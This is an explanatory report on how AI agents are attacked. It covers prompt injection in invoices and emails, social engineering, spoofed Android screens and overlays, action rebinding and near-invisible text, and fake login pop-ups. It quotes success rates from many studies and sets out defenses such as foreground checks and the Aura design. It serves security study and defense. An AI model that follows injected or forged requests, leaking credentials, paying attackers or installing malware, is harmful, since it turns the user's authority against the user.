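# Fake interfaces, compromised orchestrators and social engineering as threats to AI agents

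## How can someone misuse an agent's authority without stealing its credentials?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model observes something and chooses an action, and the software carries out that action for a user. Agents read email, operate browsers, write code and move money. To do this they need the user's authority, which they get through credentials. A credential is anything that proves authority to a service, such as a password, a key, an access token or a logged-in browser session. An attacker who misleads an agent can use its credentials through the agent, which is easier than stealing them.

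Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, its bank account and a browser. An employee tells the agent to pay the invoice that a supplier sent this morning.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent toolkit, describes a cycle that fits the invoice job as follows:

1. The software sends the model the employee's request, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
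2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request for the software to do something, such as searching the inbox for the supplier's name.
3. The software runs the call and collects the result, in this case an email with an invoice attached.
4. The result goes back to the model, which chooses again. It might open the attachment, then check the balance, then order the payment.
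5. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the employee reads that the invoice is paid.

The model only writes out a payee, an amount and a reference. The software connects to the bank and sends the order with the company's credential attached. The request can be checked before the software executes it. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, lets a developer approve some tools automatically, block others, and require a person's approval for the rest. If the software refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as its next result and typically tries another way.

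So credentials are mostly used at the third step. The email token and the bank key are stored in the software's configuration. The browser fits this pattern less closely. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's website, contrasts tools that start an isolated browser with an extension that attaches to the user's own browser, with its cookies, sessions and history. With the extension, the agent is logged in to the same sites as the user.

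These credentials carry little information about what the user wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the task or the recipient, and that a fixed key works for whoever presents it. The bank in the example can see that the key is valid and the order is well-formed, but not why the agent picked that account number.

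### Confused deputies, injected prompts and plain lies

An attacker can manipulate an agent into ordering a fraudulent payment, which has the same result as copying the bank key and using it from another machine. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the two attacks as separate threats and says of the manipulated agent, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The attacker doesn't need to widen the agent's permissions because its existing authority is enough, as *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) observes of malicious add-on instructions.

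Someone who lacks a program's authority can trick the program into using it for them, a failure called the confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The operators had also let the compiler write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it and the billing data was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify which master's authority it was using for which file. The remedy was to give the compiler, for each file, an unforgeable token (a capability) that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. Debugging output could then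 go only to files the user was authorized to write.

That remedy depends on a clear division that the invoice job lacks. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that the question used to be which principal the deputy was serving, but for an agent it is what the principal intended. The employee did want a payment from this account but never typed in the payee.

Usage of the term varies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it only when the user giving the command lacks a permission that the agent has, such as when an employee asks an over-privileged agent for everyone's salary. That definition excludes the invoice fraud, because the employee is allowed to pay suppliers. The broader sense, in which the attacker can be an outsider whose text the agent reads, is more useful here.

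One way an outsider can get the agent to act is prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025) describes a case much like the invoice example, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a legitimate-looking invoice, and the assistant that extracts the payment details replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. This works because the model receives the employee's request and the supplier's attachment in one long text. On each pass through the loop, as GitHub's *The agent loop* notes, the model gets the whole history, including the user's message and all earlier tool results.

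Databases once had a weakness similar to prompt injection, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed it with queries that mark the typed text as data, so the database cannot execute it. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that no equivalent fix is in sight for language models. A model has no separate channels for data and instructions; it predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can label outside text, such as an invoice, as data and train the model to respect the label, which lowers the risk but does not enforce a separation between data and instructions.

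The other method needs no instruction to the model. Suppose the email says, in the usual tone of an accounts department, that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the new details, and both claims are false. This is social engineering, which means using deception and persuasion, rather than a technical exploit, to obtain an action or a secret. It would work on a clerk for the same reasons. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a similar example, a refund request that claims a department head's approval. Nothing in the text of such a message is suspicious, and whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the approval happened.

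In practice, prompt injection and social engineering overlap. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to rely more on social engineering, and reproduces one that outside researchers had found against ChatGPT in 2025. The attack was a bland follow-up email about a company restructuring. Along with a few routine action items, it claimed that the assistant had full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. It worked half the time in testing. The email is prompt injection because it contains instructions, and social engineering because it persuades by a false claim of authority. An agent that obeys it becomes a confused deputy, because it uses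 the user's access for the attacker's purposes. The first two terms describe how the attacker gets in and the third describes what goes wrong, so all three can apply to one incident.

An agent cannot pay invoices if it defends itself by ignoring anything in them that would steer its actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions, includes a bill payment that the system ought to allow, in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and the agent has to take the account number and amount from that file. Third parties also make reasonable requests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) adapts a banking task from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, so that the friend who is owed a refund asks for it to go to a sister's account. A person would probably want to know about that request before deciding, even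 though it has exactly the same form as a fraudulent one.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent cannot avoid both kinds of error when a genuine request and a fraudulent one look identical to it. Suppose the agent receives the same email about new bank details on two mornings, with the same evidence behind it, but the change is genuine on one morning and a thief wrote the email on the other. Whatever policy the agent follows, it pays with the same probability *p* both times because it has nothing to tell the two cases apart. It wrongly pays the thief with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering one error raises the other by the same amount. To reduce both, the agent needs more evidence, such as a cryptographic proof of who sent the message, a record to check the claim against, or an answer from the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian grant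 that their theorem does not show that such indistinguishable pairs must always exist, since that depends on what a given agent can verify. Much about a supplier payment can be verified, for instance by telephoning the supplier, so the argument applies most strongly to agents that have no such way to check.

### Where deception can enter

The terms "core" and "hub" also help to locate an attack. The core of an agent system is the part that makes decisions, which includes the model and the software that turns its output into plans and actions. A hub is a component that other components' messages, tool calls or credentials pass through. One program can be both. An orchestrator is a kind of hub that splits a task, assigns the parts to apps or sub-agents (further agents that each handle one part) and combines their results. Writers use these terms inconsistently. GitHub calls the program that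 runs the tool loop "the orchestrator", while Surapani and colleagues use the word for the model that plans the work.

In the invoice job, an attacker can deceive the agent through what it sees. The invoice may be forged, the email may contain false information, and the page that looks like the bank's may belong to someone else. UI spoofing means presenting a false interface element, app or page as genuine. An agent that works from screenshots has to judge the page by its appearance, much as a person does.

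An attacker can also misuse an agent's authority through the component that plans or relays its work. Surapani and colleagues describe how this can happen when an orchestrator hands payments to a finance sub-agent. The user authorizes only a summary of the invoices in an inbox, but the orchestrator reads a message requesting a payment and passes the request to the sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the payment. The bank authenticates the caller but cannot tell that the request came from a stranger's email. This attack works even though no component is malicious. An attacker who does control a component has a simpler task, because agents tend to trust each other's messages. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an agent with high privileges may accept a forged message from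 a compromised agent with low ones. Designs that route all traffic through a single hub try to contain this risk, but they make the system more dependent on the hub.

Finally, an attacker can exploit what the person sees before approving an action. The employee may approve a prompt that shows the supplier's correct name and the correct amount but omits the account number, and so send the money to the wrong account. An approval protects the company only if the prompt matches the order and the click really is the employee's. This requires a trusted path, a channel between person and system that untrusted software can't imitate or use to answer in the person's place.

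### Trusted components

In security engineering, a component is called trusted if the security of the whole system depends on it, whether or not it is reliable. If a trusted component fails, nothing else stops the damage, so engineers try to keep such components few and simple enough to check.

The invoice system has to trust the bank's servers and the software that holds the key. If that software executes whatever payment the model requests, the system has to trust the model too. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption, common in this research, that the user is trusted, outside content is untrusted, and the agent between them is "honest but vulnerable". Such an agent doesn't intend to steal, but its behaviour depends on text that an attacker can write, so a bank account's security shouldn't depend on it. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey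 of agent security, adds that the agent's permissions stay fixed while its reliability changes with what it has just read. For example, the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

David C concludes that designers should assume the worst case, in which a successful injection amounts to giving the attacker the agent's tools. He favours a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to a party's level while it processes that party's information. A supplier may request money but not transfer it, so a model reading the supplier's email should be able only to request it. Surapani and colleagues arrive at a similar arrangement, in which the model proposes an action and something outside the model authorizes it.

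An order can carry a valid signature even if an attacker shaped it. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases by agents, the model that interprets the user's wishes also writes the payment mandate, using whatever is in its context. The red-team study *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on the protocol and concluded that cryptographic guarantees alone are insufficient.

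OpenAI is more optimistic that the model itself can resist manipulation. It reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes a model propose unauthorized actions less often, and count it as a first filter. The disagreement is limited, since OpenAI also recommends limits that still hold after the model has been fooled, like the cap on refunds that a customer-service clerk can issue.

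### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends heavily on how the study defines that goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined such rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They found many comparisons of these rates unsound, for reasons that also apply to agents.

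An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the number of tries. If an attack works with probability *p* on a single try, it works at least once in *k* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 1% and *k* = 392, the number of tries in one re-examined study, this probability is 98%. The study compared its own method's best-of-392 result, 89%, with a rival's single-try result, 31%, and concluded that its own method was more effective.

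Another is the judge, the person or program that decides whether a run counts as a success. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measured rate is then TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Their measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of wrongful passes and wrongful failures on each system.

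In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated attack services against ten real agent applications. They judged success from the applications' own records, such as new transactions, rather than from the agent's claims. Overall, the services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs, including runs that achieved only part of their goal, such as exposing one of four credentials. One of the 46 scenarios was the invoice fraud, in which the attacker put text in the invoice fields to try to get a payment. Each service tried it three times, and none succeeded. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a result means the service failed to demonstrate the attack, and that the agent may still be insecure.

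Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails got an email assistant to send an unauthorized reply 0.67% of the time. The rate was 96.7% when an attacking model could see the assistant's standing instructions and rewrite its email after each failure. Persistence explains only part of the increase, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The 96.7% is compatible with the zero for the invoice because the tests differed. Zhou and colleagues allowed one injection per run against an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini and asked for a bank transfer, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian allowed up to 45 emails per scenario against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked for a reply.

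## Can a fake screen deceive an agent that reads screens?

A fake screen can reliably deceive an agent. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) told five open-source Android agents to log in to the messaging app WeChat. A malicious app on the same phone detected that WeChat was starting and covered it with a copy of its login screen. Each agent entered the user's credentials into the copy in all 20 of its trials.

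### How an agent perceives an interface

An agent can perceive an interface through a screenshot, a list of the interface's elements, or both. Screenshots require a model that accepts images as well as text. The list comes from the software that draws the interface. A browser keeps a tree of the elements on a page, such as headings, fields and buttons, and Android keeps a similar tree for an app. Both also provide accessibility data for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind people. These data can include a written description of a button that shows only an icon.

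*Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight phone agents. Three work from the element tree alone, and the other five use screenshots, in some cases together with the tree. An agent that works from the tree acts by picking an element, while one that works from screenshots usually picks a point on the screen to tap.

The screenshot, the tree and what a person sees can all differ. A screenshot copies every pixel the phone has prepared for display, including those hidden by the rounded corners and the camera cutout. It also preserves contrasts too faint for most people to notice. The tree can contain descriptions that never appear on the screen, and buttons too small or too transparent for a person to find. It can also leave things out. When Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Android agents in *Mind the Gap*, one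 agent recognised a notification in its screenshot but couldn't tap it, because notifications aren't in the tree of the app underneath.

*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between the user's view and the agent's "UI desynchronization". It weakens the common safeguard of having a person watch the agent work, because the person may see a harmless screen while the agent receives something else.

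### False dialogs and overlays

Android lets an app draw windows over other apps if the user has granted it permission. An attacker can use this to put a fake "Send" button near the real one, or to lay a transparent window over the real button. The transparent window works without deceiving the model, because it receives the tap even when the model chooses the right point.

In *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues tried 11 kinds of attack on nine phone agents, including assistants that manufacturers build into their phones. All nine were vulnerable to transparent overlays and to pop-ups that appeared just before a tap.

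The fake WeChat login used a full-screen page instead of an overlay. The malicious app needed access to Android's accessibility service to detect when WeChat opened, and the fake page appeared within 50 milliseconds. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the user has included the password in the instruction, so the agent already has it when a login form appears. After the agent enters the password, the fake page closes and reveals the real WeChat. A person might wonder why WeChat was asking for a password at that moment, but the agents treated the form as the next step of the task.

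A user watching the phone may not see the fake screen. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, examined the Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial agent from ByteDance that operates apps on a virtual display separate from the user's. They installed a malicious helper app with overlay and accessibility permissions. When the agent opened Gmail, the helper app showed a false warning about a slow network on the virtual display only. The agent tapped the refresh button, and the helper app redirected the tap to a hidden action. A user who opened Gmail on the ordinary display would not have seen the warning. This was a demonstration on one product, so it gives no success rate.

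Pop-ups already worked against web agents in 2024. An earlier team cited in *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even conspicuous pop-ups got past common defensive instructions. Newer models mostly ignore standard versions of these pop-ups. Jin and colleagues tested fake dialogs in 39 tasks on four apps that users might plausibly install in unofficial versions, for example to avoid advertisements. The altered app draws the dialog inside its own window, so it needs no overlay permission. An attack counted as successful if the agent tapped "Accept".

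| Agent | Stock dialog | Adapted dialog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model for locating elements | 5.1% | 95.7% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5, a small model that can run on a phone | 27.4% | 92.3% |

The stock dialogs came from an earlier benchmark, with only the task details changed. For the adapted ones, an attacking model wrote a dialog to suit the task and the screen, then revised it based on the agent's responses, with up to 15 live attempts per task. Retries alone don't explain the difference. If a stock dialog works 2.6% of the time, 15 independent tries would succeed at least once in at most 33% of tasks. Tailoring alone doesn't explain it either, since dialogs that a model wrote for the task in a single attempt fooled Gemini 8.5% of the time. The attack needed both tailoring and retries, which is realistic because an attacker can rehearse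 on a private copy of the agent and publish only the dialog that worked.

Jin and colleagues also found that older tests could overstate safety. If a tester plants an attack on one page and the agent takes another route, the agent still counts as safe. When a security expert chose the attack locations in advance, GUI-Owl never encountered the attack in 22.9% of tasks. That fell to 6.0% when the location was based on the agent's route in an earlier run.

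### Apps that pose as other apps

An attacker can also copy an app's name and icon. Zou and colleagues put imitations of WeChat and Gmail on a phone, and Doubao opened them when the user asked for the real apps.

Agents find apps in several ways, and an attacker can exploit all of them. Some agents look for the icon on the home screen. Others ask Android to open an app by its package name, the system's identifier for it, or follow a link to a particular page inside an app. Wu and colleagues describe malicious apps that register a forged package name or intercept such a link. Android apps also carry a cryptographic signature from their developer, which is much harder to forge, but Zou and colleagues found that Doubao launched apps without checking it.

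Jin and colleagues left fake apps out of their tests because a forged icon influences only the choice of app. But that choice matters a lot, because once the agent is inside the fake app, the attacker controls every screen that follows and can make them all consistent with each other. Fake login pages on the web exploit the same weakness, with a deceptive address instead of a forged icon.

### Content that reaches only the agent

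Li and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes an app with built-in misleading content, meant to get an agent to tap a decoy button. The content stays the same whatever the user asks for, and the attacker doesn't need to know whether an agent is using the app.

To deceive agents that read the element tree, Li and colleagues added tiny, nearly invisible buttons and rewrote the descriptions of real ones, such as by marking a working record button as locked. To deceive agents that read screenshots, they put a decoy in the camera cutout and wrote the misleading text in a colour almost identical to the background. An attacking model chose the wording by testing it on sample tasks, and the evaluation used different tasks.

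The experiment covered 546 tasks in 13 open-source apps, with five agents and three models. Li and colleagues first edited the agents' input directly, and the agent's first action was to choose the decoy in 77.4% of cases on average. They then built the changes into working apps, gave each agent up to five steps and repeated every task three times. For 67.2% of tasks, the agent tapped the decoy in at least two runs. One of the four task groups asked for things the app couldn't do, such as a money transfer in a note-taking app. A decoy has less competition there because no button is correct. But the averages for the three groups of ordinary tasks were similar, between 62.4% and 71.2%. The decoys were harmless, so the rates measure how often agents chose them, not how often agents caused damage.

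False claims about the state of the app, such as a message that sharing is unavailable until the user verifies the account, worked best. Used alone and without optimized wording, they misled agents 42.3% of the time, compared with 21.4% for presenting the decoy as a shortcut and 11.7% for recommending it. Combining a false claim with a supposed shortcut raised the rate to 69.3%.

More reasoning made the problem worse in the one pairing that Li and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in an agent that reads only text. On ordinary tasks in working apps, the rate rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest. They suggest that a model that thinks for longer keeps returning to the false message and treats it as evidence each time.

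Li and colleagues showed a screenshot containing the faint text to 186 participants and had nine others use the app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the text unprompted. Even after learning where to look, 37.1% of those shown the screenshot couldn't see the text.

Zhang and colleagues found that all six models they tested could read text at 2% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro read it in all 20. The text was a harmless sentence, so the experiment did not test whether models would obey hidden instructions. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence that hidden text changes what agents do.

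An attacker can also alter the screenshot after the phone takes it. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study run on a computer and control the phone through a connection meant for developers. Four of the five save each screenshot as a file on the phone before the computer fetches it, which leaves a gap of 50 to 500 milliseconds. With each of these four agents, a malicious app with access to shared storage changed the file during that gap in at least 19 of 20 trials. The fifth agent sends the image straight to the computer, so there is no file to change.

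Each of the five agents was vulnerable to at least six of the study's seven attacks. The attacks also included reading the text the agent typed and running commands on the connected computer. In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues combined faint text, an altered screenshot and a flaw in how the agent assembled its commands. This let a phone app run a command on the user's computer, far outside the limits that Android places on apps.

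### A screen that changes before the tap

By the time an agent taps, its picture of the screen is out of date, which causes trouble even without an attacker. Zou and colleagues saw agents miss their target because a list of Bluetooth devices had refreshed while the model was thinking. Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send a message but answers an incoming call instead.

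Qian and colleagues turned this delay into an attack they call action rebinding. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a note, and the notes app is malicious. The agent takes a screenshot, and while its model is deciding to tap the button for a new note, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place. The agent taps and buys something. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen at that moment, and the agents had no way to specify which app should receive it.

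Qian and colleagues timed five of the six agents in their study, and the average time from screenshot to tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, which gives the attacker plenty of time. The malicious app needs none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, since any app may open another. None of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged it, though another tool rated its request to show notifications as dangerous. Filters that look for malicious instructions find none, because the screen is ordinary and the model reasons about it correctly.

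Redirecting a single tap worked every time. Qian and colleagues also tried 15 complete tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and buying something online. Every agent carried out at least ten of them, and two carried out all 15. Attacks that take several taps rely on the fact that an agent in the wrong app usually tries to go back and resume its task. Each return gives the attacker another chance, and Android keeps the target app as the agent left it.

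Confirmation dialogs gave some protection, because the agent takes a new screenshot before it answers one. When a request to confirm deleting files followed an unrelated screen, the agents accepted it in 1 of 60 trials. But when the malicious app had first shown a message that made deletion seem necessary, they accepted in 34 of 60. The rate ranged from 3 in 10 for two of the agents to 10 in 10 for another. With these dialogs, the timing attack also depends on deception, since the agent has to believe that the dialog belongs to its task.

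### How much depends on a malicious app

Most of these attacks work only if the user has installed a malicious app, and some also require the user to have given it powerful permissions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who use only carefully vetted app stores face less risk. These requirements most weaken the case that agents add risk when an attack uses the accessibility service. An app with that access can already read what a person types, including passwords, so the attacker gains less from the agent.

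Action rebinding differs because it depends on the agent. Without one, the malicious notes app could open the shopping app but couldn't press the purchase button. The notes app looks harmless to scanners because the agent, not the app, supplies that ability.

An agent may also install the malicious app. Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker had nothing on the phone and could reach the agent only through advertisements, messages, notifications and similar channels. They ran more than 2,000 trials on eight agents. Fraudulent advertisements, some of which posed as part of the app's own interface, succeeded more than 60% of the time against most of the agents. One agent, Mobile-Agent-E, dismissed Android's warnings and installed malware in over 90% of trials. The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

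In 44 of the tasks in a newer study by Jin and colleagues, the attacker could only publish text where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as in an email or a product review. Adapted text succeeded 78.0% to 81.8% of the time against the same three agents. This is prompt injection more than UI spoofing, but it shows that an attacker doesn't need an app on the phone to mislead an agent through its screen. The need for a malicious app does limit overlays, altered screenshots and action rebinding, but it is a much weaker reason to trust screen-reading agents in general.

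### Signs that an agent could check

Zhang and colleagues report that Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign that a system dialog is genuine. A screenshot merges every window into one image without recording which app drew which part. A border or badge wouldn't solve this, because a malicious app could draw the same one. The sign would have to reach the agent separately from the screenshot, through a part of the system that apps can't write to, and Zhang and colleagues say no such interface exists yet.

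They suggest that Android could sign interface elements cryptographically, or display sensitive dialogs from a protected part of the phone. Neither their study nor the others tested either idea. A signature could show that a permission dialog came from Android and not from an overlay. It would do less against the fake dialogs in Jin and colleagues' study, because the app the agent was using drew them itself. It also wouldn't show whether an email in a genuine mail app was deceptive.

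Developers can already have their software check which app is in the foreground. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the foreground app with the expected one before and after each action, and taking a new screenshot if they differ. This would expose the fake WeChat login, which belonged to another app. A check immediately before the tap would also stop most action rebinding, because an attacker would have only the moment between check and tap to exploit, rather than several seconds. The check would miss an overlay, since the genuine app stays in the foreground underneath. It should identify apps by the developer's signature, because names can be forged.

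Restricting the agent to a list of approved apps can backfire. Qian and colleagues found that a restricted agent treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the malicious one, which made the next round of the attack more reliable. The restriction took effect only after the tap, so the software has to block the tap itself to prevent the harm.

Other defenses each protect only one channel. Sending screenshots directly to the computer leaves no file for an attacker to alter. Increasing an image's contrast can expose faint text, and blurring can remove it. Li and colleagues noticed that small models often missed faint text, perhaps because they compress images more, but they caution that heavy processing may make agents worse at their ordinary work. Asking the user to confirm risky actions helps only if something other than the model's reading of the screen triggers the question,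 because a model that mistakes a payment for a routine step won't ask.

### Replacing the screen with structured requests

Zou and colleagues propose replacing screens as the interface between agents and apps. Their design, Aura, gives each app its own agent, which runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. A privileged system agent acts as the orchestrator and sends structured requests to the app agents. All traffic between the agents passes through a hub called the Agent Kernel, which belongs to the operating system and runs in a hardware-protected area of the phone.

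In the invoice job, the system agent would ask the mail app's agent for the invoice and the bank's agent to pay it. It would never look at a banking page, so an attacker would gain nothing by imitating one. It also wouldn't tap points on a screen, so another app couldn't redirect its taps.

Forged identities would still be a danger, and Aura tries to prevent them with signed identity cards. A central registry checks each developer and signs a card that ties the agent to its developer, its app and the user's account. The card also lists all the permissions the agent may ever use, *S*<sub>max</sub>. If a step needs the permissions *P*<sub>req</sub>, the kernel rejects it unless *P*<sub>req</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>max</sub>. For example, a calculator can't ask for the user's contacts, whatever the system agent requests.

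The kernel also labels data by origin. It marks data from websites and other outside sources as tainted, along with anything the agent derives from that data. If a sensitive action, such as a payment, would use a tainted value, the kernel stops and prompts the user. The supplier's account number would trigger this check because it comes from an email attachment. A separate language model compares sensitive actions with the user's original request, so part of the protection still depends on a model's judgement.

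Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents. Aura completed 33 of 35 ordinary tasks (94.3%), while the Doubao versions completed 26 and 27. On 45 high-risk tasks, Aura carried out the harmful action in 2 (4.4%), while the Doubao versions did so in 19 (42.2%) and 18 (40.0%). Aura took about 69 seconds per task, compared with 441 and 513 for the Doubao versions.

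These results provide little evidence about fake screens. Only 10 of the high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao already resisted all 10. The difference came from the other 35 tasks, most of which tested whether an agent would carry out a harmful or improper request, such as endorsing hate speech or forwarding a passcode. Aura also ran on a simulated phone with mock app interfaces and a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its design. The argument that Aura protects against UI spoofing is based on its structure, and no experiment with hostile apps has tested it yet.

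Aura also moves trust to other components. Its system agent has much less power than Doubao, which can capture the screen and simulate any touch. The system agent can't operate third-party apps directly, and the kernel holds it to the limits on its own card. But it must still understand the request, choose app agents, keep track of the session and work out which permissions each step needs. If it misunderstands the job, it can send a well-formed request to the wrong app, and the kernel's fixed rules will allow that request if it is within the permitted limits.

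The app agents also have to be trusted to some extent, because neither the system agent nor the kernel sees the raw data inside an app's sandbox. Zou and colleagues therefore expect each app agent to judge the content it handles. An app agent signs the results it reports, which proves where they came from but not that they are true. The registry must not certify imitations, because a fake banking app with a valid card would pass every identity check.

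## When do agents hand passwords and private data to whoever asks?

Agents are most likely to give away private data when the request looks like the next step of the task. Suppose an agent visits a supplier's website to fetch an invoice and finds a box with an instruction to confirm the company's bank login before downloading. Safety training teaches models to refuse orders such as emailing the company's passwords to a stranger, which would have no place in this task. A login request is harder to refuse because logging in is so often legitimate. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found login pages on about 359,000 domains in a list of the million most popular. An agent that refused all logins and forms would be useless, so it has to judge whether the task requires the login.

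Attackers succeed much more often when they tailor their requests to the agent's task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six leading models on copies of Gmail, Amazon and four other popular sites. The attacks misled the agents in 25% of cases on average, and mentioning the user's task could make an attack six times as successful.

### Two tests for a suspicious request

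*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls such requests AgentBait and proposes two tests for them. One is whether the page contradicts what the agent already knows (α = 0) or not (α = 1). For example, an email from a misspelt version of the bank's domain contradicts the real address in the agent's instructions, but a false claim about a sale may contradict nothing the agent knows.

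The other test is whether the requested action serves the user's goal. The value γ is −1 if the action conflicts with the goal, 0 if it only seems to fit, and +1 if it is part of the goal. For an agent that is supposed to read product reviews without disclosing anything, submitting a home address scores −1. Entering a bank card number to register for an ordinary website membership scores 0, and giving a name and phone number to sign up for a course scores +1.

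A high-risk act counts as the result of AgentBait if α = 0 or γ ≤ 0, which covers five of the six combinations of α and γ. In the sixth, the page contradicts nothing and the user wanted the act, so any danger comes from the task itself.

Wu, Hong and colleagues combined five types of persuasion, four attacker goals and these five patterns into 100 set-ups. They placed each set-up in five scenarios, such as shopping and job applications, and gave the resulting 500 tasks to five open-source agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to a browser. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, ranging from 62.6% against Skyvern to 72.0% against LiteWebAgent. All five frameworks ran on GPT-4o, an old model from 2024, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the overall success rate.

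| | Act conflicts with the goal (γ = −1) | Act seems to fit (γ = 0) | Act serves the goal (γ = +1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page contradicts what the agent knows (α = 0) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Page contradicts nothing (α = 1) | 55.4% | 75.2% | not an attack |

How well the act fit the goal changed the success rate by up to 28 points, while a contradiction lowered it by only two or three. The agents took some account of whether the act suited the goal, but almost none of whether the page was genuine.

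The type of persuasion mattered less. Requests disguised as an extra step in the workflow succeeded 76.0% of the time, and requests made in the name of a trusted party 75.8%. The rates were 69.8% for promised rewards, 65.2% for claims that most users had already complied, and 62.6% for appeals to urgency.

Wu, Hong and colleagues also varied the wording on a course registration form. With no added persuasion, the agents completed the unsafe step 55.0% of the time. Adding a sentence that presented the step as necessary for that course raised the rate to 78.4%, while a sentence about a different course lowered it to 48.4%. When the form explicitly said the step was optional, the rate was still 65.0%. The percentages for individual agents are all multiples of a twelfth, which suggests about a dozen runs per agent and wording, so the smaller differences may be noise.

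The agents granted unnecessary permissions, such as access to the camera, in 80.9% of the relevant tasks, but gave up card numbers and other sensitive identifiers in 56.4%. They explicitly refused in 72.4% of all failed attacks. In the rest, they ran out of time, got stuck or chose the wrong part of the page.

That clumsiness can make agents look secure. On copies of 26 real websites, the attack success rate fell by 12.4%, mainly because the agents struggled with more complicated pages. When Wu, Hong and colleagues left out the runs that had failed for such reasons, the rate was above 70% again, so a more competent agent would lose this protection.

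### A login that the task doesn't need

Guo and colleagues studied a single request of this kind. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, with a login button and a close button, that presented logging in as necessary to continue. The agents' 1,175 tasks were ordinary ones, such as finding or comparing information. The attacker didn't know the task or the agent's model, and used another model to write a plausible reason for logging in, based on the page's content.

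The login button led to a page, controlled by the attacker, that requested private details the agent had received as background to its task. The attack counted as successful only if the agent typed them in. In tests of four models with the framework Browser Use, the agents clicked the login button 93% of the time and entered the details 86% of the time. With GPT-4o in three differently designed agents, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, with a range of 68% to 89%. One of those agents had a separate component to validate its progress, but it didn't prevent the leaks.

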